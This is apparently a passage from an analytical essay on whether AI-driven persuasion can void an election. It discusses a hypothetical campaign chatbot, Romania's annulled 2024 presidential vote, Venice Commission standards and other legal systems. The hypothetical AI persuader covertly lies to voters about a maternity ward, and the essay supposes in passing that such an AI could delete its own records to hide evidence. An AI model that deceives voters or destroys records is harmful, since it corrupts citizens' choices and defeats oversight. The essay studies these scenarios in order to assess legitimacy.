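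Investigators could not run such an experiment after polling day, because the persuader would already have talked to everyone it was going to reach. They could test the same persuasion on other voters, but those voters would know who had won, and perhaps that an AI had been involved.

Persuasion also wears off, so the timing of each conversation matters. In the stealth experiment, people whose chats had offered an opening for the message in the 24 hours before the final survey showed about three times the average effect. Only 24% of respondents had such an opening, and Velez and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish cause, because participants chose what to chat about. A conversation in September might have won Nadia over for a fortnight and worn off by election day. It might also have led her to put a Hale sign in her window, which influenced a neighbour who never used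 the chatbot.

The effect of Hale's system is even harder to estimate if Moss's system talked to the same people, because it would then depend on what Moss's had said and in what order. Experiments with one chatbot and one voter can't measure that. Other causes, such as a scandal or a rise in unemployment, affect the same voters during the same weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that generative AI is entering processes that are already complex, which makes it hard to trace changes in their results back to it.

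People who run campaigns make this mistake too. Pham and colleagues describe how Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination credited its data-driven tactics with winning the Iowa caucus, then dropped its psychological profiling after losing South Carolina. If the profiling had little effect, it doesn't explain either the win or the loss.

The best evidence might be in the campaign's own records. If Hale's campaign had skipped some randomly chosen districts to measure how well its persuader worked, the official returns would show the difference without revealing anyone's ballot. But a campaign that expected a court to use those returns against it would have good reason not to run the test.

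### When nobody can establish the answer

Someone who accepts the outcome test can coherently say that Hale either has the right to govern or lacks it, even if nobody ever finds out whether the persuader decided the election. People can be wrong about legitimacy, so they can presumably be ignorant of it too. But this makes legitimacy much less useful. Moss's supporters have to decide whether to accept Hale's laws, and civil servants have to decide whose orders to follow. If legitimacy is meant to settle disagreements between citizens, as Peter holds, a condition that nobody can check cannot settle them.

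One response is to presume the winner legitimate until someone proves otherwise. Past elections give this some support. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results and that traditional influences outweighed it. A presumption against the winner would also let any losing side cast doubt on the result just by showing that a chatbot had been used. But presuming legitimacy rewards whoever hides the evidence best, and the AI that wrote the messages could also delete them.

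Ruling out a decisive effect is often easier than proving one. Suppose the records show that Hale's persuader told the lie about the maternity ward to 300,000 Moss supporters. Even if a quarter of them switched, which is about the top of the range for the open conversation about basic income, that would be 75,000 votes, too few to reverse the result. An investigator wouldn't need to know why anybody voted as they did to conclude that the lie didn't decide the election. If the persuader had told it to three million, the same calculation would show that it could have been decisive, but not that it was.

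In that second case, the investigator could combine the two tests. The first would ask whether the manipulation was serious, based on what the persuader said and who knew it was speaking for Hale. The second would ask whether it reached enough people to have plausibly changed the winner. Moss's supporters would not have to prove that Moss would have won. This standard will sometimes deny the right to govern to a candidate who would have won honestly, which harms the people who voted for that candidate. That seems fairer when the winner's own campaign caused the doubt than when a stranger did.

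Missing records could be treated in the same way. If Hale's campaign had deleted its persuader's conversations, nobody could calculate the maximum number of votes it might have switched. It would be reasonable to assume that this number exceeded the margin of victory, since otherwise a campaign could protect its victory by destroying the evidence. That assumption is much harder to justify if a foreign ministry ran the persuader, because Hale never had the ministry's records.

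## When courts annul an accurately counted election

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a presidential election should stand, although it didn't know how many votes covert influence had changed. A recount had just found nothing wrong with the totals. The Clogger election also had an accurate count and an unknown number of changed votes, but investigators have had much more trouble establishing AI's role in Romania.

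### The annulment in Romania

Romania's presidential election goes to a second round unless a candidate wins a majority in the first. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled at about 5%, came first with 22.94%, or more than two million votes. Elena Lasconi of the centre-right came second, a few hundredths of a percentage point ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, the Social Democratic prime minister. Georgescu had not taken part in any televised debates, but Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) reports that he received millions of views on TikTok in the last days of the campaign.

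Two losing candidates asked the court to annul the first round. One of them, Cristian Terheș, alleged fraud in the votes for Lasconi, the runner-up, and on 28 November the judges ordered officials to recount every ballot, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024). The recount could not have revealed anything about TikTok. On the same day, the Supreme Council of National Defence announced that cyber-attacks had aimed to influence the election and that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labelling him as a candidate. On 2 December, after what Verfassungsblog calls a partial recount, the court found no fraud and confirmed the first round.

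Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's announcement. OSW's *Romania*, an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, summarises the notes. According to them, companies in several countries had run Georgescu's social media campaign through fake accounts and bots, reportedly about 25,000 of them, and the businessman Bogdan Peșchir had spent about €1 million promoting him on TikTok. The intelligence services thought that the scale and coordination suggested a "state actor", which they did not name. The court received new complaints and announced on 5 December that it would consider them only after the runoff on 8 December. On 6 December it opened a case on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. By then about 37,000 Romanians abroad had voted in the runoff.

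Romania voted again in May 2025. Officials barred Georgescu from standing (DFRLab, *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections*, 2025). Nicușor Dan, a centrist, beat the nationalist George Simion with 54% of the vote (Al Jazeera, *Romanian prosecutors indict pro-Russian former presidential candidate*).

Challenges to the annulment failed. Ștefan (2025), in *Ploiesti Court of Appeal suspends execution of Constitutional Court's decision*, reports that an appeal court judge declared the annulment void in April 2025, but Romania's High Court overturned that ruling, according to EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), rejected Georgescu's complaint without deciding whether the annulment was justified. The European Convention's right to free elections covers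 the choice of a legislature, and the judges found that Romania's president is not part of one.

### The court's reasons and the theories behind them

In *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), usually called Decision 32, the Constitutional Court of Romania held that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates and to protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence. The judges found that one candidate, whom they did not name, had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and exploited social media platforms' algorithms. They considered the "manipulation of the vote" all the more evident because his material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising.

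This argument is mainly about autonomy, and it fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation. Viewers who mistook an organised campaign for spontaneous enthusiasm had no reason to discount it. The right to accurate information also concerns voters' competence. But a missing label shows only that viewers may have been wrong about who was promoting a video. Someone who watched it and agreed with Georgescu might have voted for him even if it had been labelled.

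The judges also found that Georgescu's exposure had reduced other candidates' online exposure in direct proportion, and that the candidates therefore no longer had equal opportunities. But any candidate whose videos become popular takes attention from rivals, so the complaint holds only if Georgescu got his exposure by means the others could not lawfully use.

The third reason was that Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which the judges thought plainly inconsistent with the size of his campaign and with the intelligence notes. Hidden funding matters to equality because it lets rich supporters buy influence secretly. It also violates a thick procedural condition that officials can check without judging any voter's reasons. The judges did not say how much undeclared money they thought was involved, and concluded only that the breach raised suspicions about the fairness of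 the election.

The judges did not estimate how many votes the hidden campaign had moved. It would have been easier to argue that the campaign changed which candidates reached the runoff. Romanian law allows the court to annul a first round if fraud did this, and only a few thousand votes separated Lasconi, in second place, from Ciolacu, in third. A campaign that took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi could have changed Georgescu's opponent. But bad weather in one county could have done the same, and a court that accepted this argument would have to doubt every close race for second place.

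### What investigators have shown about AI

Decision 32 mentions AI several times but does not identify any AI system, message or account. The judges relied partly on guidance about AI in election campaigns that the Venice Commission adopted the same day.

More evidence came in September 2025, when Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, described a Russian influence operation that used bots, trolls and microtargeting. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia, and that since 2022 the operation had used nostalgia, conspiracy theories, religion and alternative medicine to influence opinion. Florența said that a growing number of messages made with AI were creating tension and then going viral. Because he was describing a continuing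 problem, it is unclear how many of these messages date from the 2024 campaign. He described posts and fake accounts, whereas the largest effects in experiments have come from systems that hold long conversations with voters.

The investigative outlet VSquare reports that prosecutors have also accused Peșchir of helping to finance a network of more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that produced over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. Fake comments like these would fit the "fragmented" manipulation that Pham and colleagues describe, because they make it look as if a movement already exists.

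The New York Times, however, reported in December 2024 that the declassified documents contained no evidence of a Russian role. It added that, according to an investigative outlet, a centrist party was behind one TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party may have wanted to take votes from another far-right candidate, in which case some of the hidden promotion came from people who never meant Georgescu to win. In February 2026, Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a report quoting TikTok's statements to the Romanian authorities and the European Commission. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok said it had seen no proof that the 25,000 accounts were working together. TikTok has an interest in saying so, but it is also better placed than anyone else to know.

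An experiment by the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* leaves open whether the cause was manipulation or ordinary users watching his videos. The European Commission was still investigating TikTok in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

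Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, has struggled to explain the annulment. On 27 November 2026 he said the court had acted because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Later that day he clarified that the decision did not rest directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean there had been no attempts (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). Decision 32 never mentions Russia, although it says elections must be free of propaganda campaigns by state or non-state entities. But Dan's first statement leaves out the judges' finding that the campaign had misinformed voters. On 3 December 2026 he said a promised official report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

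Georgescu is now on trial, and *Călin Georgescu a ajuns la Curtea de Apel București* (Buciu, 2026) reports a hearing on 2 December 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of discussing a plan for men with military training to turn protests violent, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). He denies wrongdoing. A conviction would not settle whether anyone manipulated the election, because the alleged discussion took place after the annulment.

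### The Venice Commission's standards

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission answered in general terms in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (January 2025) and declined to examine the facts of the Romanian case.

It treats annulment as a last resort, because the judge "overrules the expression of the opinion of the people". Voters must normally be able to trust that their vote is final. A court may annul an election only if it clearly establishes serious irregularities that may have affected the outcome. The irregularities must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result, but requiring proof that they changed it would be "too high a hurdle". This standard resembles the combined test for Hale's victory, which is whether serious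 manipulation reached enough voters to have plausibly changed the winner.

The Commission recognises that wrongs in a campaign are harder to measure than wrongs in a count. If officials lose ballots, a court can compare the number lost with the margin, but nobody can count the votes that a hidden advertisement changed. But the Commission does not conclude that courts should ignore campaigns, because campaign rules would then lose their effect. It asks judges to be especially open about their evidence and reasoning. A court that acts on its own initiative must itself explain why it thinks the wrongs may have changed the outcome.

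It also separates the content of a campaign from its funding and transparency. Freedom of expression usually protects candidates' political statements, and the Commission finds it hard to see how the content of their messages could at present justify annulling an election, though hidden money and undisclosed sponsorship could. The lie about the maternity ward would therefore probably not be enough to annul the Clogger election, but Hale's campaign would be much more vulnerable if it had broken the law by concealing who ran the persuader or who paid for it. The moral theories would mostly treat the lie as more serious, because it did more than the campaign's accounts to spoil Nadia's choice. But a court that rules on undisclosed money doesn't have to decide which political claims are true.

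Courts must not rely solely on classified intelligence, which the Commission would allow only as context, and they must let the affected candidates submit evidence and arguments. Iohannis had made the Romanian notes public, so the court's evidence was no longer secret, but outsiders could not easily check the notes' conclusions. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had been unable to refute the accusations. The judges opened and decided the case on the same day, which gave him little opportunity to do so.

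### Criticism and defence of the court

*Venice Commission*, an article by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes from the Commission's report that the annulment violated several of the Commission's standards, though the Commission itself did not say so. OSW called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Lasconi, who had the most to gain from the runoff, called the decision "trampling on democracy". She and her supporters suspected that it was meant to give the Social Democrats, whose candidate had narrowly missed the runoff, another chance.

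Verfassungsblog points out that the court confirmed the first round on 2 December without asking for the defence council's classified findings, although some information about them was already public. In October, the court had excluded another nationalist candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, partly for her statements against NATO and the European Union. One judge dissented on the ground that no law allowed the court to invent such a condition. The exclusion made it easier to suspect that the judges objected to Georgescu's politics.

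Defenders reply that the judges had a constitutional duty to oversee the election and had seen new evidence. The Venice Commission accepts that evidence of manipulation that emerges later can justify reopening a confirmed result. Waiting until after the runoff might have been worse, since the court could then have had to remove a president-elect. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, treats the case as proof that Russia can interfere in Western elections. The rerun also weakens the suspicion about the Social Democrats, because neither candidate in its runoff came from their party, though this doesn't show what anyone expected in December.

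The defence supports the court's power to act more strongly than the way the court used that power. Serious evidence of hidden promotion justified an urgent inquiry, but it is much less clear that the evidence justified cancelling an election in one day, with no hearing and no attempt to assess the effect on the result.

### Standards in other legal systems

In General Comment No. 25, the UN Human Rights Committee says voters should be free of "manipulative interference of any kind", which seems to support the Romanian court. But the same paragraph says states should respect and implement the results of genuine elections, and the Committee does not explain how much interference stops an election from being genuine. It allows states to limit campaign spending to protect voters' free choice, so the paragraph is easier to read as asking for good rules before the vote than as a test for annulling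 the result afterwards.

Germany has a more precise test. The Christian Democrats narrowly won the 1999 state election in Hesse, and the public later learned that they had kept secret accounts abroad and used some of the money in the campaign. Hesse's constitution allowed an election to be annulled for immoral conduct that affected the result. In February 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this provision narrowly, and the result stood. Under the court's interpretation, parties and private individuals can invalidate an election only by coercing or pressuring voters, or by improperly influencing them in a comparably serious way. There must also have been no adequate defence through the courts, the police or ordinary campaigning. Conduct below that threshold does not void an election, even if it is unfair and illegal.

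By this standard, Georgescu's alleged hidden funding would probably not have been enough by itself to justify annulling the election. The condition about defences is more relevant to AI. Moss could answer a televised lie the same evening, so a German court would have little reason to intervene, but Moss might learn of a lie told in private conversations only after polling day. The German test therefore gives a reason to treat private persuasion more strictly than public persuasion, although the judges were not thinking of chatbots.

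In February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court required campaigns to label AI-generated material and banned deepfakes made to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown. Campaigns may use chatbots to talk to voters, but the chatbots must not simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose the right to stand or, after winning, lose office. Brazilian law on electoral abuse is close to a process test, because judges must consider how serious the conduct was rather than whether it could have changed the result.

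In 2021, before it had any rules on AI, the court took away the seat of Fernando Francischini, a member of the Paraná state legislature, because he had falsely claimed in a live Facebook broadcast on polling day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. The case was unusually easy to prove because he had made the claims himself, in public. An AI system that secretly tried to persuade voters in separate conversations would leave much less evidence.

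Other countries' rules would cover even less of the Clogger election. Norway's parliament can order a new election after an extraordinary event, such as a disinformation campaign, but only if it prevented many people from voting. Malta's constitution mentions foreign influence as a possible ground for annulment, which would apply only if a foreign state ran the persuader.

Legal systems also differ in how likely an effect on the result must be before a court annuls an election. Suppose Hale's campaign illegally concealed the persuader, which told the lie about the maternity ward to three million Moss supporters. The lie changed the winner if it led more than about one in thirty of them to switch to Hale.

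| Standard | What the court must find | The concealed lie to three million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Norway and Romania | An effect on the result is more likely than not | Met only if the court thinks more than one in thirty probably switched |
| Venice Commission | Genuine and objective doubts about the result | Probably met |
| Germany | A concrete and not entirely remote possibility of an effect | Probably met on this point, but the conduct must also be serious enough |
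| Austria | A breach of a rule meant to prevent manipulation in the election procedure | Depends on whether such a rule covers campaigning |
| Brazil, for loss of office | Sufficiently serious abuse | Could be met however few voters switched |

The Venice Commission places Romania among the countries where annulling an election requires an effect on the result to be more likely than not. Romania's Constitutional Court avoided the specific provision on annulment and relied on its general duty to oversee the election, so it did not have to show that the result would probably have been different.

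### What annulment costs

Cancelling Romania's first round discarded the votes of about nine million people, most of whom had nothing to do with any manipulation. They could vote again, so annulment was less drastic than taking away their vote. But the Venice Commission notes that a repeated election is never quite the same, because the circumstances will have changed. In Romania, Georgescu, who had won the most votes, was no longer on the ballot. The Commission found in 2009 that most member states did not exclude candidates merely because their violations had led to the cancellation. Excluding Georgescu needs a separate justification, because people who sincerely voted for him in November could not choose him again in May.

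Annulment also gives incumbents a worrying incentive, because it can keep them in office. Iohannis, whose decision to declassify the notes began the process, was due to leave office on 21 December 2024. The annulment extended his term, and he stayed until he resigned the following February. He may not have wanted this, but a less scrupulous president could ask friendly intelligence officers to find a suspicious network of accounts whenever the opposition won. AI makes such networks easier to find, because some supporters of nearly every candidate will use it.

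A rival could also create the evidence. If fake support can get a victory annulled, a candidate who expects to lose has a reason to buy it for the favourite. During the 2025 campaign, the former prime minister Victor Ponta's TikTok videos received only a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes. His campaign described this as a bot attack, and according to EDMO, TikTok removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed him. Dan had reported similar activity.

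Even honest judges would make mistakes. Suppose manipulation decides one close election in twenty, and a court annuls 80% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 close elections, it would correctly annul four and wrongly annul nine or ten. These figures are invented, but when decisive manipulation is rare, most annulments will be wrong even if the court is fairly accurate. With a stricter standard of proof, the court would wrongly annul fewer elections but miss more real cases.

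Finally, annulment can damage the trust it is meant to protect. The Romanian judges said they aimed to restore citizens' confidence in the democratic legitimacy of public authorities. Instead, prosecutors received 600 complaints about the annulment and opened a criminal file in July 2026 (Marin 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). In November the nationalist party AUR, led by Simion, published a report of more than 430 pages accusing the court (Antipa 2026, *Raport AUR despre alegerile anulate*). Public trust does not by itself determine whether Dan's presidency is legitimate, and it would not have done so for Georgescu's. But if the evidence was too weak to justify the annulment, Georgescu's supporters have a real objection, because they lost a result they had won under the rules. That objection would apply to the president elected in the rerun as well as to the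 court.

### Leaving a defective election in place

A serious flaw in an election doesn't by itself mean that a court should cancel it. Criminal law similarly limits what officials may do about a wrong result. In many countries, if a witness lies and a jury acquits a guilty person, prosecutors can charge the witness but cannot simply try the defendant again. The acquittal was a mistake, but prosecutors who could reopen any acquittal would use the power against innocent people too. Because officials make mistakes and have interests of their own, the best rule for them may be one that sometimes protects the wrong person.

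Similarly, the Venice Commission says that annulling an election must do less harm than accepting the result with its defects. The German Constitutional Court annuls an entire parliamentary election only if letting the allocation of seats stand would be intolerable. Both tests depend on consequences that have little to do with how the winner won. A president with few powers and a two-year term can do less damage than one who controls the courts, and voters who can soon remove the winner have less need of a judge's help. If Hale might use the presidency to prevent another fair election, the case for annulment is stronger, even though the persuader's conversations were the same.

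The timing of an annulment also matters, and Romania's came before anyone had become president, when Georgescu had only qualified for a runoff. The judges could have let the runoff go ahead after the intelligence became public. Voters would then have known about the alleged network and the undeclared money, and Georgescu could have won only if a majority chose him anyway. For theories that value autonomy, this would have been a useful test of whether people stood by their votes after learning about the influence. But voters would have had only four days to absorb the evidence, and the runoff would not have helped Ciolacu's supporters, whose candidate might have qualified for it without the hidden campaign.

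The Clogger election has no second round. If investigators discover the persuader before Hale takes office, a new vote would be less disruptive than one held two years later, when Hale has appointed ministers and signed laws that people have relied on. A new vote helps only if the persuader cannot start again. The Venice Commission says the state must resolve the problem before the new election, which might mean shutting the system down, publishing its conversations and giving Moss time to answer them.

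A court can leave Hale in office without declaring that the campaign behaved properly. It can publish its findings, and prosecutors can charge those responsible. Hale may then have only provisional authority, governing because officials cannot establish that anyone has a better claim. Moss's supporters could obey Hale's laws for that reason and still deny that Hale won the right to make them.
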